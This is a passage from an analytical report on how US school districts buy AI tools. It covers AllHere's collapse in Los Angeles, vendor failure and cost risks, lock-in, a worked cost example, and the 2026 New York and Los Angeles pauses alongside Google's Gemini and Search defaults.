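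Carvalho has said that he played no part in choosing AllHere and that the company won the contract through the bidding the law requires. Keierleber and Moore obtained a calendar invitation for a meeting at district headquarters on 18 January 2023, the month before the district asked for bids. The consultant had called the meeting and invited Smith-Griffin and several senior district staff, but nobody has confirmed that it took place.

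### What a former engineer reported

Chris Whiteley ran software engineering at AllHere until the company laid him off in April 2024. He then warned the district, its inspector general and state officials that the chatbot mishandled student records, and said none of them replied, according to Keierleber's *Whistleblower* (2024).

Whiteley said the chatbot put students' personal information into every prompt it sent to the underlying AI model, even when it was irrelevant to the question. When a student typed only "Hello", he said, the system fetched that student's grades and progress towards graduation. He also said AllHere shared these prompts with other companies unnecessarily, and sent seven out of eight requests to servers abroad, including in Japan, Sweden and Canada. The district's contract barred AllHere from storing student data outside the United States without written consent, and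 a district official told the Los Angeles Times that the practices Whiteley described would break the contract.

Whiteley knew of no breach that had exposed a student's records, and Carvalho said the company had denied the allegations. The inspector general's office interviewed Whiteley, but its reports for 2024 and 2025 do not mention AllHere. Carvalho promised a task force of outside experts that would finish in about three months. By March 2026, some 19 months later, the task force had published nothing, so the district had still not told families whether Whiteley's allegations were true.

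AllHere's bankruptcy also raised doubts about what would happen to student data. According to *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (Young, 2024), the contract said that the data belonged to the district and that AllHere had to delete a student's information on request. But a company with hardly any employees may not be able to find every copy or prove that it has deleted them. A bankrupt company's data can also be one of the few things it has left to sell. When ConnectEDU, a college and career planning service, went bankrupt in 2014, the Federal Trade Commission warned the court that selling its student data might break the company's own privacy promises.

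### What would have caught it

Several of AllHere's weaknesses were visible before the launch to anyone who asked the right questions.

| Check | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| See a similar product working in another district | AllHere was known mainly for text messages about attendance |
| Get a full list of customers and call some | It never had more than 31 customers |
| Ask what share of the company's income the district would provide | Los Angeles was by far its largest customer |
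| Read what the chatbot sends to the AI model | Whether a simple greeting brought up a student's grades |
| Ask who earns a commission on the sale | A consultant close to the superintendent later claimed $630,000 in commission |

AllHere's customer list might have revealed the most. The company's website said it had worked with more than 8,000 schools in 34 states, Education Week reported, but its 31 customers could hardly have covered that many states. Only three of them were bringing in more than $100,000 when the company collapsed, according to Keierleber's *Feds Charge Once-Lauded AllHere AI Founder in $10M Scheme to Defraud Investors* (2024).

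Asking for the company's accounts might not have helped. Prosecutors allege that in 2021 Smith-Griffin told investors AllHere had earned $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned $11,000, and that she claimed contracts with New York City and Atlanta that did not exist. When the discrepancies came to light, prosecutors say, she set up an email account for an invented financial consultant and used it to send false documents to her largest investor. If investors with millions of dollars at stake were deceived, a school district could have been too. Phoning a claimed customer, such as the technology director in Atlanta, is a check that is much harder to fake.

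Awards did not help schools spot this risk either. *Time* magazine named AllHere one of the world's top education technology companies in April 2024, two months before the company furloughed staff.

The low price was another warning. Michael Feldstein, a longtime education technology consultant, told Young that linking nearly all of a district's systems could cost about $60 million, ten times what AllHere was being paid. He was guessing without having seen the work, but a bid that far below an expert's estimate suggests that the bidder does not understand the job. James Wiley of the market research firm ListEdTech found that the contract did not mention some of the data the chatbot would need, which suggests that the district did not understand the job either.

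A smaller start would have limited the damage even if every check had failed. The district tried Ed with about 1,000 students before the launch, then planned to reach everyone within months. Ashok Goel, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, has been developing a similar chatbot for adult learners since 2016, and eight years later only 60 or 70 of the university's roughly 3,000 classes had used it. Rob Nelson of the University of Pennsylvania would rather put $10,000 into each of five projects run by teachers, which together would cost one-sixtieth of what Los Angeles paid.

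### How often vendors close

School vendors close for many reasons besides alleged fraud. inBloom, a nonprofit with $100 million from the Gates Foundation and other donors, offered to store student records for whole states. It announced its closure in April 2014, a little over a year after launching, because parents objected and New York's legislature barred the state from sharing student data with it, which a check of its finances would not have predicted.

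Edmodo, a free social network for classrooms, signed up more than 100 million users but earned too little to survive. NetDragon, a Chinese company, bought it in 2018 and closed it in September 2022, leaving teachers a few weeks to save their lessons and class records.

The only published failure rate for AI companies in education comes from Jeremy Roschelle of the nonprofit Digital Promise, who guessed in July 2024 that only about a third of new start-ups selling AI products to schools would last another year. The failure rate is probably lower among companies that districts seriously consider, since many of the others never win a contract. Among new American businesses of every kind, about a fifth close within a year and about half within five, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A company's age is only a rough guide to its risk of failure, though, as AllHere was eight years old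 when it collapsed.

These rates matter to a district that makes many small purchases. If it buys five tools from five start-ups, each with a one-in-five chance of closing within the year, the chance that at least one closes is about 67%. The district should expect closures and plan for them, but with each one it will lose a small tool instead of a platform that every classroom depends on.

### Why heavy use costs the vendor money

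Older school software costs its maker very little per extra user, so a company like Instructure, which makes Canvas, can offer a district a fixed yearly price. But an AI vendor pays for computing every time a student asks a question. Most AI start-ups pay another company to use its model, and the charge depends on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads and writes.

Suppose a vendor charges $15 per student per year for an AI tutor, and each session costs it five cents in model fees.

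| How often a student uses the tutor | Sessions per year | Cost to the vendor | Left from the $15 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 36 | $1.80 | $13.20 |
| Every school day | 180 | $9.00 | $6.00 |
| Every school day and again at home | 360 | $18.00 | −$3.00 |

When a district pays a flat price per student, the vendor makes the most money on students who never log in and loses money on the heaviest users. Most students have barely used their AI tutors so far, which is why vendors can afford to charge these prices. Training teachers is supposed to increase use, so a district that trains its staff well could become less profitable for its vendor, which might raise the price at the next renewal.

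Feldstein, the consultant who doubted AllHere's price, argues in *Today's AI is Economically Unsustainable for Education* (e-Literate blog, June 2026) that this problem will limit AI in schools for years. Schools work to annual budgets and cannot run losses, so they need fixed prices. Vendors cannot offer fixed prices if their own costs have no ceiling. Feldstein expects companies to restrict AI features, for example by replacing an open chat box with a few buttons, and to remove some features that schools already use.

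Feldstein's evidence comes from business. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April, and an employee at the travel company Priceline said a routine renewal was four to five times more expensive. But software developers were running AI agents, which can work for hours and use huge numbers of tokens. A student who asks for feedback on a paragraph uses very few. Feldstein also acknowledges that the price per token has collapsed. His argument that AI is unaffordable for education is therefore too strong when applied to a reading tutor, but it is a good warning about any product that promises every student an AI agent at a flat fee.

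Vendors may also be charging schools less than the service costs because investors are covering the difference. According to leaked accounts that Kotran cites, OpenAI lost $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, or about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Much of that loss presumably comes from developing new models, so OpenAI may not be losing money on each answer, but it still relies on investors to keep funding it. The free version of ChatGPT for teachers, which ends in June 2027, also depends on that funding.

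If investors lost patience with AI companies, prices could rise or fall. Companies that had been subsidising customers would have to charge more or close. But unused computing capacity would become cheap. Kotran reports that rental prices for Nvidia's newest chips had already fallen 31% in three weeks in June. A vendor could also switch to a model that anyone can download and run. Feldstein thinks this would help a little but not enough. Such a model would probably be enough for simple tutoring, though somebody would still have to pay for the computers and check that it was safe for children.

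A district can protect itself from price rises with a cap, as Rhode Island advises, but the cap moves the risk to the vendor. A large company can absorb a loss on one contract, whereas a start-up whose costs double under a fixed price will have to lose money, switch to a cheaper model or close. A cap therefore makes a small vendor a little more likely to fail, and a district that insists on one should also require the vendor to say when it changes the model.

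### Losing the model

A product can stop working even when its vendor is healthy, because the model it runs on may belong to another company. This happened on a large scale in June 2026, when the Trump administration's move against noncitizen users led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. Bellwether correctly predicted that people would eventually regain access to these or similar models, and by November Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2.

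Schools probably lost very little, since the models had been available for less than a week and few school products could have depended on them. But the case shows that a government order can remove a model overnight, and that a district's contract with a start-up gives it no claim on the company that makes the model. A rule about noncitizens would be especially hard for schools to apply, because American public schools generally do not ask about students' immigration status and could not easily tell a vendor which students were allowed to use the product.

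A start-up that sells lesson templates and filters can move them from one company's AI model to another's, perhaps within days, while a district that bought Claude or ChatGPT directly has to find another assistant. A district that hosts several companies' models on its own platform is in the best position to switch, but most districts don't have the staff to run one.

The gradual replacement of models affects schools more often. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the Turkish trials used, so the trials' results may no longer describe what a school would buy.

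### Large firms

A large technology company will almost certainly outlast a three-year contract. Goel told Education Week that a bigger company would have cost Los Angeles more but carried less risk. It would probably have given less attention to what the district wanted.

Large firms can still change or close their products, even when they are in no financial trouble. Google replaced unlimited free storage for schools with a fixed allowance in 2022, and it shut down Jamboard, a digital whiteboard that many teachers used, at the end of 2024. A district has little influence over such decisions because even a big one provides a tiny share of Google's income. Los Angeles would have had much more influence over a small vendor like AllHere.

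A vendor's change to its product can also protect students. In January 2026 MagicSchool removed a chatbot called Raina from all its student products because of concerns that children might form unhealthy relationships with it. The school district in Bend, Oregon, had only just introduced Raina to its classrooms, according to *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot* (Baires, 2026). Parents there had protested against the chatbot, so many of them presumably welcomed its removal. But the company made that decision, and critical parents complained that the district's AI policy puts technology companies in charge.

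| | Start-up | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of closing during the contract | Substantial | Very low |
| Main danger | Sudden shutdown, or sale to a company with other plans | New terms, higher prices or the end of one product |
| District's bargaining power | Often strong | Weak, unless many districts negotiate together |
| If the model disappears | Can switch to another maker's | The district may need a new product |

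With a start-up, the district should pay little in advance and keep its own copies of its data. With a large firm, it should fix the price and privacy terms for as long as it can and keep the right to leave.

### How lock-in builds up

Lock-in occurs when leaving a vendor would cost so much that a district stays even though it would rather leave. It usually builds up through ordinary use rather than from a single contract clause, and it can do so even when the contract lets the district leave at any time.

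An AI tutor becomes harder to leave as it collects data on students. After a year, it holds thousands of students' answers and mistakes, which it uses to choose their next exercises. A district may have the right to export these records, but a rival's product may not be able to use them, in which case every student would have to start again from the beginning.

Teachers then write assignments, rubrics and saved prompts inside the product and share the good ones with colleagues. They can take a rubric saved as a document to another product, but they usually have to rebuild an interactive exercise made from one company's template. If 500 teachers have each built 20 exercises, and an exercise takes half an hour to rebuild, switching would take 5,000 hours of their time.

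If Deer Valley switched products, it would also have to retrain its 4,000 people, and their knowledge of the old product's menus would be useless.

The links with other systems are often the most expensive part. To answer questions about a particular child, Ed needed connections to the district's special education records, its central store of student data and dozens of other tools. Someone has to build, test and repair each connection. A new vendor would have to build them all again, and as Wiley pointed out, schools often do not know how complicated their own data is.

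AI itself creates little lock-in. Teachers use the same plain English with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so anyone who can use one can learn the others in an afternoon. Switching is hard because of everything the vendor has put around the model. A district that buys a general assistant and keeps its materials in ordinary files can change vendors quite easily. If the assistant is part of the office suite that also runs the district's email, the district can switch the assistant off but can't easily leave the vendor.

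### A three-year example

This example uses invented numbers to compare the effects of training, timing and vendor failure. A platform costs $1.0 million a year and would be worth $1.5 million a year to the district if every teacher used it fully. Training costs a one-time $0.4 million and raises the value teachers get from 40% of the full amount, or $0.6 million a year, to 80%, or $1.2 million.

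A district that buys and trains at the same time spends the first year at 40%, because training takes most of that year. One that trains first pays nothing for the platform until the second year. The table shows each year's result in millions of dollars, after subtracting the platform fee and the cost of training.

| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and train together | 0.6 − 1.0 − 0.4 = −0.8 | 1.2 − 1.0 = +0.2 | 1.2 − 1.0 = +0.2 | −0.4 |
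| Train first, buy in year two | −0.4 | 1.2 − 1.0 = +0.2 | 1.2 − 1.0 = +0.2 | 0 |
| Train first, but use reaches only 60% | −0.4 | 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 | 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Buy and never train | 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

If training works equally well without the platform, waiting is better for the district by $0.4 million, because it avoids a year of paying full price for a product that teachers barely use. If training without the platform raises use only to 60%, buying now is better by $0.2 million. The two plans are equal if it raises use to about 67%.

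Waiting is still better in the 60% case if teachers catch up. If the district that waited reaches 60% in the second year and 80% in the third, as teachers get used to the platform, its total is −$0.3 million, slightly better than buying at the start. Buying first is better only if teachers who trained without the product stay behind for a long time, which seems unlikely if the product is good.

The district could also rent the platform for a tenth of its classrooms during the training year, which would cost $0.1 million. If that gives everyone enough practice to reach 80% by the second year, the three-year loss is at most $0.1 million, far less than if the district bought the whole platform at the start.

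If the vendor has a 10% chance of failing in the first year, and failure would cost the district $0.5 million in disruption and lost fees, buying now costs an extra $0.05 million on average. That takes its total from −$0.4 million to −$0.45 million. The level of use at which the two plans tie falls only from 67% to 65%. In the case where buying now comes out $0.2 million ahead, the chance of failure would have to exceed 40% to reverse the result. Hardly any established company is that risky, though some of the start-ups Roschelle had in mind might be.

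If the district pays for all three years in advance and the vendor closes at the end of the first, the district loses a further $2.0 million because it has to buy a similar product for the other two. A 10% chance of this adds $0.2 million to the average cost of buying now and brings that option's total to −$0.65 million, which is worse than waiting even when training without the platform works poorly. In this example, readiness matters much more than vendor failure unless the district prepays a lot or buys from a very fragile company.

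The $1.5 million is the least certain number, because nobody can say precisely what a year of an AI platform is worth to a district. If a year at full use were worth more than $2.5 million, the platform would cover its fee even in a first year without training, and buying now would be the better plan. The example also assumes that more use is always better, which the Turkish trial with the plain chatbot contradicts. It gives training no value without the platform, although teachers who have redesigned their essay assignments would benefit either way. It also ignores the time teachers spend learning and any improvement in the products on sale a year later.

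Assuming a fixed price makes both plans look better than they should. Once the staff have trained on one platform, switching to a rival would cost the district $1.0 million: $0.4 million for new training and $0.6 million for another year at 40% use. Knowing this, the vendor could raise the yearly fee to nearly $1.2 million. The platform would then be worth barely more than it costs, but the district would still have no good reason to leave. The district would have paid for the training, and the vendor would collect almost all of the benefit. The more skills teachers learn that they could use with any product, the less a vendor can charge the district for staying.

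## Whether a district can wait: New York, Los Angeles and Google

A vendor that a district cannot easily leave can raise its price. It can also add AI to software that schools already use, and delaying new contracts does not prevent that.

### An AI tool nobody voted for

San Diego's school board learned in 2024 that some of the district's teachers were grading essays with AI. They used Writable, a tool that runs on ChatGPT and belongs to the publisher Houghton Mifflin. The district had acquired it the previous summer in a contract worth about $83,000, which Voice of San Diego (2024) found in board documents. The contract also put the high-school English curriculum on the publisher's online platform and covered dozens of training sessions over three years.

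Shana Hazan, the board's president, said she reads every item on the lists that the board approves in a single vote, but had not known that Writable used AI. The documents named Writable once and never mentioned AI. Her colleague Richard Barrera said he was not confident he would have voted for the contract if he had known.

A rule against large AI contracts would not have caught this one, because it was small and did not look like an AI contract. Other AI in San Diego arrived without any new contract. A district spokesperson could not give Voice of San Diego a full list of the AI products in use. At least eight programs used AI by then, but she said that until the past year they had no AI features, or none marketed as AI. Barrera wanted the district to write an AI policy before it signed anything new, which might have stopped Writable but not the changes to those eight programs. Alix Gallagher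 told The Markup that it is "close to impossible for districts and schools to keep up", and harder still for small ones.

Sometimes the board finds out late even when the contract is openly about AI. San Francisco's school district signed with OpenAI three weeks before asking its board for approval, according to San Francisco Public Press' *School district approves OpenAI contract bypassing board and raising student privacy concerns*.

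### The bans of 2022 and 2023

A district can still try to stop students from using AI, no matter who supplied it. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks the next month. Mills Rodrigo recounts that Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same. The bans did not last. New York's chancellor changed course within months, and by August 2023 Carvalho was considering a more permissive policy in Los Angeles.

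Those bans were easy to impose because ChatGPT was a separate website that schools had not bought and did not need, though students could get around them just by opening the site on their phones. By 2026, AI was inside reading programs, learning management systems and search engines, so a district that wanted to keep it away from students had to review its own software.

### What the 2026 pauses stop

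On 2 September 2026, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced their pause. For the 2026–27 school year, students from the city's classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade may not use software with generative AI. The rule exempts technology that a student with a disability needs, such as eye-tracking software for typing, and translation tools for students learning English.

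New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* lets high schools apply to try five AI products, with at most 50,000 students taking part across the city. Each student may join only one pilot, and each product has a set time, such as 15 minutes a week for Quill, which helps students find evidence in a text. Students on career courses may also use AI under a teacher's supervision. Every high-school student must take two 45-minute lessons on AI. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons but not to grade. Companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, are banned in every grade.

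Los Angeles announced its own pause later the same day, surprising even some district officials. The pause is simpler and stricter, because it bars all the district's students from using generative AI on school devices for a year.

| Measure | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT bans, 2022–23 | One chatbot on school devices and networks | Other AI, and ChatGPT on students' phones |
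| New York, 2026–27 | Students' use of generative AI through eighth grade | Teachers' planning, high-school pilots, career courses and purchasing |
| Los Angeles, 2026–27 | Students' use of generative AI on school devices, in all grades | Use by staff, and by students on their own devices |
| Portland, from June 2026 | New purchases of generative AI until staff finish an inventory | Use of products that schools already have |

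Portland's freeze delays buying, and a district that stops buying may still have students who use AI every day. The two September pauses instead stop students from using AI, which a district may go on paying for. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), a reporter asked whether the city was cancelling its contracts for products such as the reading tutor Amira. Ailish Brady, an adviser to the mayor, said that schools would switch off the AI where they could, including in Houghton Mifflin's products, and would stop using a product altogether where they could not. She did not say what would happen to the contracts, so New York may be paying for features that it has switched off.

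New York had also tried a delay in buying, when it paused software purchases over the summer.

### Who pressed for the pauses

Most of the pressure for a pause came from parents. Before New York published its preliminary guidance in March, it heard from an outside advisory council that included Google, OpenAI and other companies hoping for contracts, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*. By then about 1,500 people had signed a petition for a two-year pause, and several of the city's parent-led education councils had passed resolutions supporting a moratorium. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 29 of the 51 City Council members signed a letter in June saying the city had not involved parents and teachers enough in the guidance. Samuels admitted that month that the draft had "missed the mark".

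The campaigners got half the time they had asked for and nothing close to a ban in high schools. Mamdani said one year was long enough to judge the results and that the city would extend the policy if necessary. Teachers in the campaign told Mills Rodrigo that they still wanted tighter rules for high schools, limits on how staff use AI and a clear way to measure whether a tool works. In Los Angeles, parents from Schools Beyond Screens came to a committee meeting to ask for restrictions, and had to rewrite their speeches when they heard that the district had agreed to the restrictions.

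Support for restrictions was much less organised in 2023, when districts could drop their bans without much trouble. Mills Rodrigo expects any district that loosens the new rules to meet organised opposition. A planned one-year pause could therefore last much longer, regardless of the evidence.

### What the districts are doing with the year

Neither New York nor Los Angeles has presented its pause as a way to free up time and money for staff training. Los Angeles says it is reviewing how classes use AI and what safeguards they need, and has given the work to a new committee. In New York, the coalition working on the city's policy will report in April 2027. When a reporter asked what the city would give teachers to deal with AI homework, Samuels said it would keep supporting them but named no programme.

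The New York officials also named no sum for training in their announcement or at the press conference. The city did claim two savings of more than $100 million around the same time, but neither came from the pause. NYC Mayor's Office (2026) expects one from modernising the way schools buy things. The other comes from cancelling a T-Mobile contract that connected students' laptops to the mobile network for $3.5 million a month, according to New York Focus' *Mamdani ends Adams’s Chromebook spending spree* (2026). At the costs in the review of coaching studies, that $42 million a year would pay to coach between 8,000 and 13,000 teachers annually. A district looking for training money may find more in old technology contracts than in AI contracts it has not signed.

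New York has done more about reviewing software. The city says it will examine every technology product in its schools and remove any that are not essential to learning. But its existing approval process checks only privacy and security, and so far the city has only promised to build the capacity to judge bias and teaching value. In early September, officials had little hard data on how much AI schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

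Schools and staff also may not accept gifts from vendors, including free software that would normally cost money. This rule should stop companies from giving a product to a few keen teachers and then using its popularity to sell it to the city, but it may make it harder for teachers to practise on the free accounts that AI companies offer them.

The high-school pilots could produce useful evidence, but their design makes this difficult. With 50,000 students, the city could detect even a small effect on test scores. But schools have to apply, so the pilots will attract keen volunteers, and the city has not said that it will choose among them by lottery. Time is a bigger problem, because a student who uses Quill for 15 minutes a week will have used it for about seven hours at most when the coalition reports in April. The city is also planning only a limited evaluation. Younger students won't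 use AI during the pause, so it will produce no evidence about AI for their age group, and the coalition will have to rely on research from elsewhere.

### Google's ultimatum

Google makes Chromebooks, the most common student laptops, and many schools assign and collect work through Google Classroom. In August 2026 the company turned on its Gemini chatbot in Classroom by default for many students under 18.

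The change affected only schools that had already let students use the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a related study tool. But Google did not ask those schools first, and several administrators learned of the change afterwards, Torney writes in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. Torney works for the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which had rated the school version of Gemini a "High Risk" to children in January. Google had announced a similar change in 2025 but did not make it.

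In early November, after New York and Los Angeles had announced their pauses, Google changed course and said it would switch off both Gemini and its search engine for school students by default, and let administrators turn each one on. From January 2027, however, schools that want Google Search will have to accept its AI features, AI Overview and AI Mode. A school that wants AI off can "have the choice to not have Search on at all", said Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, in LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026). Google later clarified that schools could keep Search while turning off Gemini and Gemini Notebook, which are separate products.

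Search for schools will guide students through a problem step by step instead of giving quick answers, which Google says responds to teachers' worries about shortcuts. Those worries are reasonable, because the AI features in ordinary Google Search completed all 180 homework assignments that the Youth AI Safety Institute gave them. The institute did not test the new version for schools, which could be better.

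Google won't offer search without AI because the two are "deeply integrated", Phillips told The New York Times. Districts have found ways to hide the part they object to, though. Fairfax County, a large Virginia district, built a plug-in that removes the AI summaries from students' search results, and Los Angeles did something similar, reportedly with another company's app. Even with these tools, Google may still use AI to rank the results, and may write a summary that nobody sees, but schools are mostly worried about students reading answers instead of looking for them. Google could presumably hide the summaries at least as easily as Fairfax can, so its refusal seems to be more a commercial choice than a technical limit.

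Some Google staff disagree with that choice. Hundreds signed a petition in November asking the company to let schools turn off AI "without disrupting their ability to use search as a whole", according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne. They wrote that press coverage made Google "look like we're punishing schools for not using AI".

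The Los Angeles district acted within days. At a meeting of the school board's AI committee on Friday 13 November, board member Kelly Gonez called Google's announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". By the following Monday, AI Overview had disappeared from searches on the district's devices. The district did not announce the change, which it describes as temporary. Parents confirmed it by sending campaigners videos of their children's screens.

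Other districts are considering different search engines, and some may drop Google products altogether. Merod (2026) reports in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* that, as of 1 December, large districts were taking a firmer position and policymakers had joined the criticism, but Google had not withdrawn its January deadline.

### What it costs to refuse

Google's announcement creates a problem for New York, which requires schools to drop any product whose AI they cannot switch off. Mamdani promised to apply the city's standards to every company, saying, "We do not care how big that company is." An AI summary fits the city's definition of generative AI because it is new text that a computer writes in response to a request. If the city applies its rule consistently, it will have to block Google Search for nearly 600,000 children in January. Otherwise it will need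 a filter like the one in Los Angeles or an exception for the largest supplier.

Losing Google search would do less damage than Gonez's word "hostage" implies. Districts don't store gradebooks or lesson plans in a search engine, and students can learn to use another one in minutes. DuckDuckGo, a smaller competitor, has offered a version without AI answers. Google Classroom and Google Docs are harder to leave because districts have years of work stored in them. If Google ever says AI can't be separated from Docs, a district that objects will find it much harder to refuse.

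New York has already shown how hard it is for a school system to refuse a supplier whose software it runs on. In August the city's school board failed to approve a $1.65 million contract with Oracle. It approved the contract in October, after officials warned of disruption, though some members voted for it reluctantly (Zimmerman, 2026, *Oracle deal wins NYC school board approval*). The sum is tiny compared with the city's budget, so the disruption of leaving must have mattered far more than the price.

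A contract could protect a district from unwanted AI by giving it the right to refuse new features without losing existing ones. The teachers' union's rider with Microsoft does not give districts that right for search, and Google has not signed a rider, so Los Angeles had to find a workaround.

A workaround takes staff to write the plug-in, or to choose the app and check what it does with students' searches, and then to repair it whenever Google redesigns the page. Amanda Kordeliski, the president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive that many school librarians' districts have at least stopped students from chatting with the AI summary. A district with nobody to watch for new settings may not know that it has a choice.

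### Whether pausing helps

The pauses do not cover the chatbots that students use at home, and enforcement inside schools is loose. When asked how the city would make teachers follow the policy, Mamdani said it trusted them and their principals to do so.

Pauses may also take away supervised practice. Jennifer Roberts, the San Diego English teacher whose use of Writable started the dispute there, also uses ChatGPT in front of her class, partly because her students "need to see it fail". A Los Angeles teacher could still show ChatGPT on a screen, but students could not try it themselves on school devices. Julie Samuels, who runs the technology industry group Tech:NYC, welcomed New York's access for career courses but wanted more than an hour a week of it. She also sits on the city's coalition, and her members would benefit from wider use.

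Little evidence suggests that a year's pause harms younger students. Trials of some AI products have reported gains, but the gains in American schools have mostly been small. Mamdani was too sweeping when he said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits students in elementary and middle school, apart from research paid for by companies that stand to profit. Still, a New York child who goes without an AI tutor until next September will probably learn about as much mathematics as before.

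Supporters also think the pauses give districts bargaining power. A company that wants its product back in New York's classrooms has to meet the city's standards, and Mamdani said the city would work with companies that try. This should matter a great deal to smaller vendors. The companies that disputed their products' inclusion on New York's list of 38 presumably stood to lose business.

Waiting matters less to Google, because New York and Los Angeles together have paused AI for just under a million students, about 2% of those in American public schools. The pauses, along with the bad publicity in August, probably contributed to Google's decision not to switch Gemini on by default. But Google made no concessions on search, and its new terms leave a district that refuses AI worse off than before. Gonez does not think the timing was a coincidence.

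Bargaining power depends on what a district can do without. Los Angeles could refuse Google's summaries because it had a way to remove them, and New York can drop 38 programs because teachers taught without them a few years ago. Neither could credibly threaten to give up Google Classroom in the middle of a school year. Districts would have more bargaining power if many asked for the same terms at once, as the teachers' union did with Microsoft, and if they prepared to switch suppliers before they needed to. A small district that can do neither will have to choose in January among Google's terms, a different search engine, and a filter from another vendor that somebody has to vet.
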